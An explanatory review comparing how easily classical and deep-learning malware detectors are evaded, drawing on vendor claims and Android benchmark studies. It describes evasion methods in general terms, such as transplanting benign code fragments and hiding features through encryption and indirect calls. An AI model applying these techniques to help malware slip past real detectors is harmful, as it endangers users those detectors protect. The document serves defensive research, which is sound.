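# Are deep-learning detectors harder to evade than classical machine-learning classifiers?

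## The claim, the two kinds of detector and how robustness is measured

Antivirus programs, spam filters and network monitors rely on detectors, which are classifiers that label a file, message, web page or traffic record as malicious or benign. A detector learns its decision rule from labelled examples, whereas older products used lists that analysts wrote by hand. Attackers respond by altering their samples until the detector labels them benign, which researchers call evasion.

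Detectors come in two broad kinds. Classical classifiers include linear models, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour models, decision trees and tree ensembles. Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many trees, and include random forests and gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost and LightGBM. Classical classifiers usually work on features that people have chosen, such as the system functions a program calls or the number of links in a message. Deep-learning detectors are neural networks with one or more hidden layers of computation between the input and the score. They can work on chosen features or on raw data, such as the bytes of a file.

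Since about 2015, security vendors and some of the press have claimed that deep-learning detectors are harder to evade. They usually argue that an attacker can hardly guess features that a network has learned for itself, and that a non-linear boundary between malicious and benign samples is harder to cross than a linear one. Another argument is that a small change to a sample should have little effect on a detector that takes in thousands or millions of numbers.

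### Where the claim came from

Early claims compared deep-learning detectors with signatures, the stored fingerprints of known malware that older antivirus programs look up. In *Deep Learning on Disassembly Data*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Davis and Wolff (2015) argued for pattern recognition on the ground that signatures "are easily fooled". That November, the start-up Deep Instinct (2015) launched a product, promising "unmatched protection against unknown and evasive cyber-attacks". The analyst in its press release compared the product with signatures and with sandboxes, which run a suspect file in isolation and record its behavior. The release does not compare the product with classical machine learning.

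Press coverage followed quickly. MediaPost's *Baidu Scientist Teaches AI To Identify Malware* (2015) relayed a Wired report on a neural network at the Chinese search company Baidu. Engadget's *You might not have to update next-gen antivirus software* repeated Deep Instinct's claim of 20% higher accuracy on new malware than the best protection then on sale, but noted that the claims were unverified. In February 2016 the technology site Bizety recommended neural networks against malware that rewrites its own code with every copy. It listed Deep Instinct, Baidu, Symantec and Cylance among the companies claiming to have such products, but doubted that they could keep false alarms low.

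In 2016, vendors began comparing deep learning with classical machine learning. Caspi (2016), writing in *Deep Learning* as Deep Instinct's chief executive, called the detection rates of classical models on hand-picked features "abysmal". He compared detecting new malware to recognising a picture of a dog after a percentage of the pixels has been modified, since by some estimates most new malware differs from known malware by less than two percent. This is about as close as the early vendor statements come to the argument from dimensions. Caspi also wrote that the network learns useful "high-level, non-linear features" on its own from millions of raw files. Dark Reading's *Introducing Deep Learning* drew the same contrast and attributed the older method's weakness to human error in choosing features.

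A fuller version appeared a year later in the World Economic Forum's *How an artificial brain could help us outsmart hackers* (2017). The article argues that even hundreds or thousands of hand-picked features represent only a fraction of the data in a file, so attackers can easily modify the file to evade detection. A deep network, it says, takes in all the raw bytes. The article cites unnamed benchmarks in which deep learning found more malware with fewer false alarms.

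Tom's Hardware's *Deep Instinct* gives figures for one test from the period, a trial on 16,000 malware samples in which Deep Instinct's network recognised 98.86% and established antivirus products averaged 61%. Some of the samples had been automatically mutated without changing their function, and the article raised the question of whether the company had found a trait of malware that no mutation can remove. But the network had trained on about 8,000 of these samples, and the rivals were commercial products, not classical classifiers trained on the same files.

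The more basic problem is that mutating a file is not the same as evading a detector. An automatic mutator changes a file without regard to any particular detector, while an evader looks for a change that the target detector gets wrong. A network can handle the first kind of change very well and still fail badly on the second. In the Baidu team's own slides, *AI Based Antivirus*, Wang (2016) blurs this distinction by listing "More difficult to evade" as an advantage while concluding that the system works only on variants of known malware.

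Help Net Security's later article *The fight to stymie adversarial machine learning is on*, which presents the work of the vendor Deep Instinct, acknowledges that attackers can exploit deep-learning models. It also describes how the makers of the Emotet malware evaded classical machine-learning antivirus by filling their files with benign code that never runs.

### Early objections

Researchers had disputed the premise before Deep Instinct launched anything. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first circulated in December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) studied inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a model answer wrongly and with high confidence. The paper argues that "linear classifiers have the same problem", which many readers had thought was particular to deep networks, and attributes the weakness of neural networks to their largely linear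 behaviour. If that is right, the argument from non-linear boundaries is much weaker, because a network that is formally non-linear may still respond almost linearly in the region where the attacker is working.

In July 2015, Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* rebutted a list of myths, including the claim that deep learning is more vulnerable than other machine learning. His group had fooled every model it tested, including nearest neighbour, and the most resistant technique it had studied so far was deep learning with adversarial training (training on attacked samples so that the model learns to classify them correctly). His examples came mostly from image recognition. A lecture, Goodfellow (2016), has the heading "Not just for neural nets" and starts its history of the problem with an attack on a spam filter in 2004.

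Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017) replied to the security vendors in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, which cites the Davis and Wolff talk, the Bizety piece and Wired's report on Baidu. They wrote that companies "assert" that deep learning could turn the tide against malware, but that deep networks share a flaw with most if not all statistical learning models. Their detector worked on Windows audit logs, each reduced to 10,000 yes-or-no features that record whether an event or short sequence of events occurred. A standard network classified 93.99% of the unaltered test samples correctly. Attackers with full knowledge of the network then added at most ten events to each malicious sample, equal to 0.1% of the features. The network's accuracy on the altered samples was 30.00%.

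This is strong evidence that depth alone does not protect a detector, and the small change clearly still affected the result. Wang and colleagues attacked only neural networks, though, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a linear model or a tree ensemble would have been harder to evade on the same logs.

### How each kind of detector reaches a score

As a toy example of an attacker's starting point, suppose a detector checks three features of a program, each recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether it encrypts files (*a*), contacts an unfamiliar server (*b*) and comes with help pages (*c*). The attacker's ransomware has *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.

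A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. In this example, the score is 2*a* + *b* − 3*c* − 1, and anything above zero counts as malicious. The ransomware scores 2 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 2, so it is classed as malicious.

A decision tree asks a chain of questions and ends in a number, and a tree ensemble combines many such numbers, here by averaging three:

- Tree 1 gives 0.9 to programs that encrypt files and lack help pages, 0.4 to those that encrypt files and have them, and 0.1 to everything else.
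- Tree 2 gives 0.8 to programs that contact an unfamiliar server and 0.2 to the rest.
- Tree 3 gives 0.1 to any program with help pages. Without them, it gives 0.7 to programs that encrypt files and 0.3 to those that do not.

The ransomware gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.8, well above a threshold of 0.5.

A neural network puts hidden units between the features and the score. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, a network might have two units, *h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b* − *c* − 0.5) and *h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *c* − 1.5), and a score of 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 1, again with a threshold of zero. The unit *h*₂ stays at zero unless a program both encrypts files and has help pages, as one would expect of backup software. Help pages therefore lower the score more in a program that encrypts files than in one that doesn't, which is a non-linear effect.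 For the ransomware, *h*₁ is 1.5 and *h*₂ is 0, so the score is 2.

Now the attacker adds help pages, and *c* becomes 1.

| Detector | Threshold | Score before | Score after | Effect of a tiny increase in *c* from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0 | 2 | −1 | score falls, at a rate of 3 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | none |
| Neural network | 0 | 2 | −1 | score falls, at a rate of 2 |

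All three detectors now label the ransomware benign. The weights are invented, so this agreement is not evidence about real products.

### What counts as an evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the sample after the detector has been trained and leaves the detector itself unchanged. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. Changing only the detector's input values, such as *c* from 0 to 1, is an attack in feature space. Adding help pages to the ransomware itself, so that it still runs and encrypts, is an attack in problem space. The two can differ widely, because an attacker in feature space could also set *a* to 0, but the matching real program would be ransomware that encrypts nothing.

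An altered malware file has to keep working. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, call this the main difference from attacks on images, where a change only has to escape the human eye. To keep the malware working, many experimenters permit only additive attacks, which add benign-looking content and remove nothing. Wang and colleagues did so because deleting a file access might break the malware's internal logic.

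An attack that modifies a real file can still break it. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) searched malware files for a short stretch of bytes, on average under half a percent of the file, whose replacement would change a detector's classification. They note that an attacker would still have to rewrite that stretch by hand without losing the malicious function. Success rates measured in feature space, or on files that nobody has run, will usually overstate how well an attacker would do.

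A robustness test must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, as in the audit-log experiment. Wang and colleagues argue that their figures therefore give a lower bound on resistance, which holds only if the attack was the strongest one available. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the detector's outputs. Fleshman and colleagues gave their attacker no knowledge of the algorithm, the training data or the features, and in one experiment allowed queries to a single model. A numerical score is much more useful to an attacker than a bare verdict of "malicious", because it shows whether a change helped a little. A black-box attacker may also train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and prepare the attack on that.

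These terms narrow the vendors' argument, because learned features that are hard to guess can hinder only an attacker who has to guess them. They offer no protection against a white-box attacker, and their protection against a black-box attacker depends on how much the detector's outputs reveal.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of initially detected malicious samples that the detector labels benign after the attack. If a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious samples and the attack makes it label 45 of those 90 benign, the attack success rate is 45/90, or 50%, and detection falls from 90% to 45%. The rate excludes the ten samples that the detector missed before the attack, because the attack did not cause those misses. Fleshman and colleagues followed this rule in their test of functional modifications, altering only files that the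 detector had already classed as malicious.

The attack success rate can mislead when reported alone. A second detector might catch only 60 of the same 100 samples and lose 15 of them to the attack. Its attack success rate would be 25%, half that of the first detector, but both would still catch 45 samples. The second is more robust if robustness means losing a smaller share of detections, but the two are equal if it means the number of samples still caught, so a study should report both.

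Some papers use other measures, which must be converted to an attack success rate. In the audit-log experiment, the 30.00% is the share of altered samples that the network still classified correctly. The test set held 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign samples, and the network made about 360 errors on it before the attack. If the attack covered all 3,000 malicious samples, its success rate was between 66% (if all those errors were missed malware) and 70% (if none were).

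Robustness measurements also depend on the false-positive rate, the share of benign samples that a detector flags as malicious. A detector outputs a score, and whoever deploys it picks the threshold for flagging a sample. As Fleshman and colleagues note, they can calibrate it to any false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold is therefore an easy way to make a detector look robust. At the extreme, a detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In the toy example, moving the linear model's threshold from 0 down to −1.5 defeats the attack, because the altered ransomware scores −1 and the detector flags it again. But a program that does none of the three things also scores −1, so the detector now flags that as well.

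Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because benign files far outnumber malicious ones on most machines. On a million benign files, a rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means 1,000. Two detectors can be compared only at the same false-positive rate. The Tom's Hardware report of the trial doesn't allow this comparison, because it mentions the company's claim of very few false positives but gives no figure for the company's network or for the products that averaged 61%.

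### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether the type of model makes a difference, an experimenter has to keep the training and test data, the false-positive rate, the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's budget the same. The budget is how many features the attacker may change or how many queries they may send.

The claim as vendors make it combines two differences between detectors, the type of model and the features it uses. The World Economic Forum article compares a classical model on hand-picked features with a neural network on raw bytes. If the network wins, the reason may be the raw bytes rather than the type of model. Fleshman and colleagues also distrust hand-picked features, and they left out models that depend on the header of a Windows program because an attacker can edit the header easily. But they still tested both a neural network, MalConv, which processes a whole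 file byte by byte, and a much older and simpler kind of model, which looks for short byte sequences and had a million features. So a classical classifier can also work from raw bytes, and with a great many features. Comparing whole products is still reasonable for a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the model or the features made the difference.

Finally, the attack has to suit the model. Many of the best-known attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. They compute how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, then change the inputs in the direction that lowers it. In the toy table this works on the linear model and the network, where the slope points to the help pages. The tree ensemble has no slope to follow because it is built from yes-or-no tests. A tiny increase in *c* changes none of their results and leaves the score at 0.8, so a gradient attack stops there, even though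 one whole step in *c* lowers the score to 0.43. Testing a tree ensemble's robustness therefore requires an attack that tries whole steps or searches the branches exactly.

The same mistake is possible with some networks. MalConv first looks up a list of numbers for each byte value, and gradients cannot pass through that lookup, so Fleshman and colleagues judged the usual image attacks harder to apply to it. This hinders one method of attack but does not make MalConv robust. Fleshman and colleagues grant that such attacks on individual models are possible, and Aryal and colleagues describe a gradient-based attack on a malware detector that, like MalConv, uses a convolutional network.

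Anderson and colleagues attacked tree ensembles with a black-box program that learned by trial and error which harmless edits to make to a Windows file. Fleshman and colleagues give its success as 16%, against 13% for edits picked at random. The white-box attack on audit logs succeeded roughly two-thirds of the time, but that difference doesn't show that trees are much safer. The two attackers had different knowledge, data and permitted changes, so the figures depend as much on the attackers as on the detectors.

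## Android apps: linear models, trees and neural networks on the same features

Android malware is the best domain for comparing the two kinds of detector, because researchers have built linear, tree-based and neural detectors on the same features for more than a decade. The features come from Drebin, a 2014 detector that uses a linear support vector machine. Drebin extracts them from an app without running it and records them as text strings, which include the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses in its code.

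In 2017, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues trained a neural network on the same kind of strings. Their detector, DeepDrebin, has two hidden layers of 200 units each and originally took in 545,333 features. Grosse's team also attacked it in feature space, choosing which features to alter by their influence on the network's output. This attack can only add features. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) later used it as one of 26 attacks on Android detectors, but all six detectors were neural networks.

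In 2020, Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues moved the attack into problem space by transplanting pieces of code from benign apps into malware, so that each change in the features came from real code. They attacked two linear detectors, Drebin and a variant called Sec-SVM, which evens out its weights so that no single feature counts for much. They reported an evasive version of every malware sample they tried. By then, researchers had evaded both deep-learning and classical detectors on Drebin features, but with different attacks, so the results didn't show which kind was harder to evade.

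### Twelve detectors and one list of features

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, come much closer to a fair comparison. They attacked twelve existing detectors that all use the same 10,000 Drebin strings as features. The strings were chosen by their weight in a linear model, which should, if anything, favor the linear detectors.

The data are 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. VirusTotal runs each app through about 70 antivirus engines, and an app counts as malware if at least two of them flag it. About one app in ten is labeled malware. Each detector is trained on the 2021 apps and then updated every month. It scores the month's new apps, a simulated analyst supplies the true labels for the 400 apps with the least certain scores, and the detector learns from those. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

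Two of the twelve detectors are linear (Drebin and Sec-SVM). Four are tree ensembles: a random forest, LightGBM, LSE-Forest, whose structure makes its robustness easier to verify, and MonoGBT, a monotone detector, meaning that its score can never fall when features are added. The other six are neural:

- DeepDrebin, the plain network.
- RAMDA, which pairs a classifier with a second network that tries to reconstruct each app's features and treats a poor reconstruction as suspicious.
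- HCC, which learns to place similar apps close together before it classifies them.
- TIF, whose training aims at features that stay informative as apps change over the years.
- DRMD, which learns by reinforcement, that is, from rewards for good decisions.
- MalCertain, a network with a linear model that corrects some of its benign verdicts.

Five attackers then try to evade each detector. All of them draw on a bank of 33,280 code fragments from benign apps and may add at most 100 fragments to a malware app. They differ in what they know and how they choose:

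- The blind random attacker adds fragments at random and knows nothing about the features.
- The informed random attacker knows which features the detector reads and skips fragments that would change none of them, which leaves 3,143 distinct ones.
- EvadeDroid tries a random fragment and keeps it only if the detector's score drops.
- AdvDroidZero also sees the score and uses it to search a tree of possible changes. It can edit the app's declared permissions as well.
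- The white-box attacker knows the model and at each step adds the fragment that lowers the score the most.

The fragments came with a record of the features each one adds. Herzog and colleagues computed the modified apps' features from that record without building the apps. Every change therefore corresponds to actual code, but the modified apps might not run.

### What the attackers achieved

The table gives attack success rates in percent for the eleven detectors that are not monotone. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the retraining data included attacked apps.

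| Detector | F1 without attack | Blind random | Informed random | AdvDroidZero | EvadeDroid | White-box | White-box, attacked apps in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5 | 66.8 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sec-SVM (linear) | 26.9 | 68.5 | 99.6 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Random forest (trees) | 38.3 | 78.7 | 92.6 | 79.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 |
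| LSE-Forest (trees) | 24.2 | 87.8 | 97.8 | 87.9 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 38.1 | 67.6 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| DeepDrebin (neural) | 37.5 | 49.5 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 55.4 |
| RAMDA (neural) | 36.3 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 36.5 | 64.4 | 36.2 |
| HCC (neural) | 38.1 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| TIF (neural) | 39.6 | 57.4 | 90.2 | 46.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
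| DRMD (neural) | 43.6 | 49.2 | 97.0 | 46.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 26.0 |
| MalCertain (neural) | 29.9 | 82.6 | 96.3 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 95.7 | 90.7 |

Against the white-box attacker, the type of model makes almost no difference. The attack succeeds at least 95.7% of the time on every detector except RAMDA, and nine of the eleven detectors miss every malicious app they had caught before the attack. Monthly retraining on unaltered apps did not help.

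Weaker attackers do evade some detectors more often than others. AdvDroidZero evades DeepDrebin 30.2% of the time, against 78.4% for Drebin and 90.0% for LightGBM. Both AdvDroidZero and the blind random attacker evade four neural detectors (RAMDA, DeepDrebin, DRMD and TIF) less often than any classical one. Taken alone, these four seem to support the vendors' claim, at least against attackers with a limited method or limited knowledge.

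But HCC is also a neural network, and AdvDroidZero evades it 99.8% of the time, the highest rate for any detector in the test. The attack's success rate ranges from 15.3% to 99.8% against the neural detectors, but only from 72.9% to 90.0% against the classical ones. A buyer who knows only that a product uses deep learning can therefore predict very little about how well it would resist evasion.

AdvDroidZero's low success rate against DeepDrebin, 30.2%, mostly reflects how badly its particular search suits that detector. EvadeDroid also sees a score for every attempt, and it evades DeepDrebin 99.4% of the time with a cruder method. Even the informed random attacker, who sees no scores, succeeds 76.8% of the time. AdvDroidZero's average of 46.3% against DRMD is also imprecise, because its success rate has a standard deviation of 17 points across the five training runs.

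The detectors also differ greatly in how much malware they caught before the attack. In one breakdown of the white-box attack, DeepDrebin had flagged 109 malware apps and missed all of them afterwards, DRMD had flagged 549 and missed all of them, and RAMDA had flagged 466 and missed 307, so it still caught 159. If every evaded app counts as missed, the F1 scores after the AdvDroidZero attack are 28.9 for DeepDrebin, 7.9 for Drebin and 5.7 for LightGBM, so the gap between DeepDrebin and the other two does not come from DeepDrebin catching less malware before the attack. However, the detectors did not run at a common false-positive rate, which weakens the comparison, and using F1 only partly corrects for this.

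### When attacked apps enter the training data

In practice, some evasive apps will reach an analyst, who labels them as malware, and the detector learns from them. Herzog and colleagues also simulated this. From January 2022, the white-box attacker modifies every malware app. The modified apps replace the originals in the stream from which each detector gets its 400 labelled apps a month. Retraining on these apps is a rough form of adversarial training.

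These conditions give the study's best evidence that some neural detectors are harder to evade. The attack's success rate drops from 100% to 26.0% against DRMD and from 100% to 55.4% against DeepDrebin. Among classical detectors that are not monotone, the lowest success rate is 79.6%, against the random forest, and the rate against Drebin stays at 100%. F1 under attack is 32.3 for DRMD, 17.4 for DeepDrebin and 9.1 for LightGBM, which has the highest F1 of the classical group.

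Herzog and colleagues also tested a more careful attacker, who keeps adding fragments until the detector classifies the app as benign with enough confidence that the app is unlikely to be among the 400. The ranking of the detectors changed little, though this tactic might be expected to deprive them of useful examples. The attack succeeded 20.7% of the time against DRMD, 49.5% against DeepDrebin, 72.7% against the random forest and still 100% against Drebin.

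TIF's results rule out a simple conclusion about neural networks. It reads the same strings and had the second-best F1 of the twelve without an attack, but it recovers only to 96.7%, and to 99.4% against the more careful attacker. HCC does no better than the tree ensembles.

DRMD's advantage may come as much from how heavily its updates rely on recent apps as from its being a neural network. It learns only from its newest 5,000 labels. Herzog and colleagues built another neural detector that updates only on the month's 400 new labels, and the attack success rate against one version of it fell from 97.1% to 19.7%. The baselines keep the settings of their public implementations, so the study does not show how a tree ensemble would do if it relied as heavily on recent apps.

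### Why linear models and plain networks share a weakness

The white-box results look less surprising once one writes out what a plain network does first. Let *x* be the app as the detector reads it, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros. The first layer of DeepDrebin multiplies *x* by a table of weights *W*₁, which has one column for each feature and one row for each of the 200 hidden units. Since *x* contains only ones and zeros, the multiplication just picks out the columns of the features that are present and adds them:

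*W*₁*x* = the sum of the columns *w*ₛ over all features *s* in the app

A linear model does the same thing with columns that are a single number long. When an attacker adds benign features, their columns join the sum:

*W*₁*x*′ = *W*₁*x* + the sum of the columns of the added features

Columns can contain negative numbers, so added features can cancel evidence of malice that is still in the app. Depth helps so little here because the later layers receive only the 200 totals. If the additions bring those totals to where a benign app's would be, no later layer can distinguish the app from a benign one.

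Herzog and colleagues call this sum pooling, because the network combines its learned information about each feature by adding. They checked the algebra by rebuilding trained copies of DeepDrebin as explicit sums over features, and the rebuilt versions gave exactly the same results. They also found that during the white-box attack, the share of active units fell from 28% to 13% among hidden units that on average push the score towards malware, and rose from 18% to 29% among those that push it towards benign.

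The alternative is max pooling, in which each hidden unit keeps only the largest contribution from any single feature. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that a unit *M* collects signs of malware and a unit *B* collects signs of harmlessness. The score is *M* − *B* − 1, and a score above zero counts as malicious. The malware sends text messages, which contributes 3 to *M*, and reads contacts, which contributes 1. Neither feature contributes to *B*. The attacker adds five harmless features, each contributing −1 to *M* and 1 to *B*.

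| Pooling and state of the app | *M* | *B* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, before the attack | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum, five harmless features added | 4 − 5 = −1, cut off at 0 | 5 | −6 |
| Max, before the attack | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Max, five harmless features added | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Max, one more feature added that contributes 4 to *B* | 3 | 4 | −2 |

Adding five features that each weakly indicate a harmless app is enough to evade a detector that uses sum pooling. Under max pooling they barely matter, because *M* cannot fall and the other four features raise *B* no further than the first did. An attacker can still evade detection by adding one feature that strongly indicates a harmless app, since the score subtracts *B*.

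The experiments gave results much like the example. Herzog and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum in an otherwise identical network. The informed random attacker's success rate fell from 97.1% to 77.4%, and the blind attacker's from 66.1% to 48.5%. The change barely affected EvadeDroid and the white-box attacker, which still succeeded 95.5% and 99.5% of the time, and AdvDroidZero's success rate rose from 61.1% to 76.2%. Max pooling also raised F1 without an attack from 40.9 to 45.7, so it improves the detector but doesn't make it safe.

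This derivation doesn't cover tree ensembles, because a tree tests one feature at a time and never adds up columns. But they are just as easy to evade. An added feature can send an app down a more benign branch in many trees at once, and the ensemble combines the trees' outputs.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

In the example, the attacker can still lower the score by adding *B*, because *B* has a minus sign in front of it. If the detector can only add *B* or ignore it, the score stays at 2 or above whatever the attacker adds, and the detector is monotone. A linear model is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Boosted trees need a similar constraint on every feature, and DeepDrebin needs one on every layer. Researchers had been building monotone malware detectors since at least 2018, but Herzog and colleagues ran the same test on linear, tree-based and neural versions.

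None of the five attackers ever evaded any of them. This follows from the arithmetic, so it holds for every type of model, for any number of added fragments, and for an attacker who knows everything about the model. The types differ in how much detection performance they lose in exchange, which the next table shows as F1 without an attack.

| Detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
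|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Plain network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Max-pooled network, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| Max-pooled network, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 |

F1 falls because a monotone detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless, even when it is. Malware makes up 9.5% of the test apps, so a detector that flagged every app would have an F1 of about 17. The monotone DeepDrebin scores below that, and the monotone trees and linear model score only somewhat above it. Constraining only DeepDrebin's output layer still cut F1 to 17.5, and the white-box attacker still succeeded every time because added features could lower the totals in the first layer.

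The max-pooled network loses less performance because adding features cannot lower its pooled values. Only the final step from those values to the score needs the constraint, so the rest of the network can learn without it. MalSets, the version that Herzog and colleagues recommend, therefore has a slightly higher F1 than the ordinary DeepDrebin while being immune to additions. This counts in favour of neural networks, but the advantage comes from an architecture chosen with this attack in mind, and the ordinary networks in the same study don't share it.

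MalSets also uses more of the strings in each app. The list of 10,000 strings covers only about 28% of the strings in a typical app from 2021, the training year, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occur in 2021. A detector with a fixed list cannot use any string outside it. MalSets passes every string through a general text encoder, a model that turns any text into a list of numbers, so a string absent from the training data can still affect the classification. Replacing the fixed list with the encoder raised F1 from 42.9 to 48.1 in the ordinary version and from 35.0 to 38.4 in the monotone one.

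The extra strings are especially useful to a monotone detector. If all the visible features of a malware app also occur together in some benign app, a monotone detector has to give the benign app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues report that this applies to 32% of malware with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all of them.

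It is less clear that MalSets does well because of its text encoder. A monotone max-pooled network with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no encoder reached an F1 of 40.5, slightly above MalSets, although its confidence scores were less useful for identifying its mistakes. Monotone boosted trees also improved with the longer list, but only to 28.2, and the monotone linear model got worse.

An open vocabulary also gives the attacker more options, raising the number of distinct useful fragments from 3,143 to 7,694. Even so, four of the five attackers succeeded less often against the ordinary max-pooled network once it could process every string. EvadeDroid's success rate fell from 86.4% to 71.0%, but the white-box attacker's fell only from 97.1% to 96.5%, so the change gave almost no protection against that attacker.

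### An attacker who sees only the verdict

RAMDA's 64.4% is the one white-box result that seems to show an ordinary network resisting evasion. There is good reason to doubt it, because a different attacker evaded RAMDA 99.9% of the time in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

McFadden and colleagues' attacker, Replicant, learns evasion by trial and error. It practises on a surrogate, learning which code fragment to add next and when to submit the app. It then gets 20 attempts per app against the real target, which returns only "malicious" or "benign". The study shares some authors, most of its Android apps and most of its bank of code fragments with *More Is Never Less*. Its design is better in one respect, because it tests only on malware that all seven of its detectors catch, so for a given set of features every detector is tested on the same apps.

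When its surrogate was the same type of model as the target but trained on different data, Replicant evaded the linear support vector machine 99.1% of the time, Sec-SVM 98.2%, the random forest 93.3%, DeepDrebin 96.5%, HCC 98.7%, RAMDA 99.9% and DRMD 90.2%, averaged over three sets of features. It needed an average of 3.6 attempts per app. Both the easiest detector to evade (RAMDA) and the hardest (DRMD) are neural networks, and the random forest was nearly as hard to evade as DRMD.

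McFadden and colleagues also ran the older attack that always adds the most damaging fragment, using the surrogate's scores to choose it. It evaded RAMDA 64.5% of the time, almost exactly the white-box figure from the other study. RAMDA's apparent strength therefore probably reflects a weakness of attackers that look only one step ahead. The version of RAMDA that Herzog and colleagues tested takes the larger of two scores, one from the classifier and one from the reconstruction. A fragment that lowers only the smaller score leaves the result unchanged, so such an attacker sees no benefit in adding it, even if evasion requires it. Replicant learned to add such fragments, or at least learned sequences that end in evasion.

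The same pattern is stronger for DRMD, which would have looked robust if tested only with the older attacks. The one-step attack evaded it 25.2% of the time and AdvDroidZero 14.5%, no better than fragments picked at random (16.8%). Replicant evaded it 90.2% of the time.

The rankings under weak attackers are not very consistent between the two studies either. AdvDroidZero evades RAMDA 15.3% of the time in the tests by Herzog and colleagues and 81.3% in those by McFadden and colleagues, who gave the attack less information about the target. In both studies, fewer apps evade DeepDrebin than evade the ordinary linear model or the random forest. But in the later one, DeepDrebin does no better than Sec-SVM, a linear model (56.0% evasion against 53.6%).

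DRMD's one remaining advantage is that it is harder to evade when the surrogate differs from the target in model, features and training period all at once. In that setting, Replicant got 73.0% of apps past the target on average, but only 41.1% past DRMD. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to DRMD's unusual training, which makes its decisions less like those of the surrogates. If so, DRMD would lose this advantage once attackers used a surrogate trained the same way.

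Replicant's success rate also depends on the age of the detector and on how apps are labelled. Averaged over all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, it was 70.0% on malware from the target's training year, 78.7% on malware from a year later and 95.4% after three years. When McFadden and colleagues required four VirusTotal alarms instead of two before calling an app malware, the main result rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. Neither factor has to do with the type of model, yet each changed the results by more than 15 points, so a difference of a few points between detectors is weak evidence that one is harder to evade.

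### Working apps and hidden features

Replicant only adds code. McFadden and colleagues, like Herzog and colleagues, computed its effects from known feature changes. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) instead built the modified apps and tested them. They installed the original and the modified app on a phone, operated both in the same way and compared the system functions each one called. A modified app passed only if it did not crash and still made the calls that the original made.

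Older attacks did badly in this test. Pierazzi and colleagues' original code produced 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and those 4 failed when run. After two repairs it could build all of them, but only 32 of the 50 that Scano and colleagues tested kept their behaviour (the paper's text gives 38). AdvDroidZero's original code produced 66 of 100 apps, and 28 of 50 tested samples kept their behaviour. Scano and colleagues therefore cut its success rate on Drebin in one dataset from 84% to an estimated 48%.

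Transplanted code also brings in other code that it depends on, so the repaired attack changed about 914 components per app. On Drebin, it changed 20.7 features per app instead of the planned 5.0. The benchmark by Herzog and colleagues takes its fragments from this line of work, so its success rates may be too high for apps that have to run, and the fragments' recorded effects may be incomplete. This uncertainty affects the results for all the ordinary detectors, but not the zero success rates against the monotone ones, because unplanned additions cannot lower a monotone detector's score.

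However, it can be easy to disguise an app without breaking it. DroidBreaker, an attack developed by Scano and colleagues, makes small, precise changes, and 46 of 50 of its apps passed the test. With full knowledge of the model, it always evaded both linear detectors, changing an average of 1.0 features for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. With access only to scores and at most 40 attempts, it evaded Drebin, Sec-SVM and two detectors that represent apps differently between 85% and 100% of the time, or roughly 78% to 92% after allowing for broken apps. Scano and colleagues chose their targets for variety in features, not to compare neural with classical models, so the results confirm that evasion is a threat but don't show which kind of model is harder to evade.

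DroidBreaker hides features as well as adding them. It encrypts web addresses, renames parts of the app and calls system functions indirectly, so the extractor misses these features although the app still uses them. No monotone detector has a guarantee against this. In the small example above, the monotone version of the max-pooled detector scores the malware at 2. If the attacker hides the text-message feature, *M* drops from 3 to 1, the score falls to 0, and the detector lets the app through.

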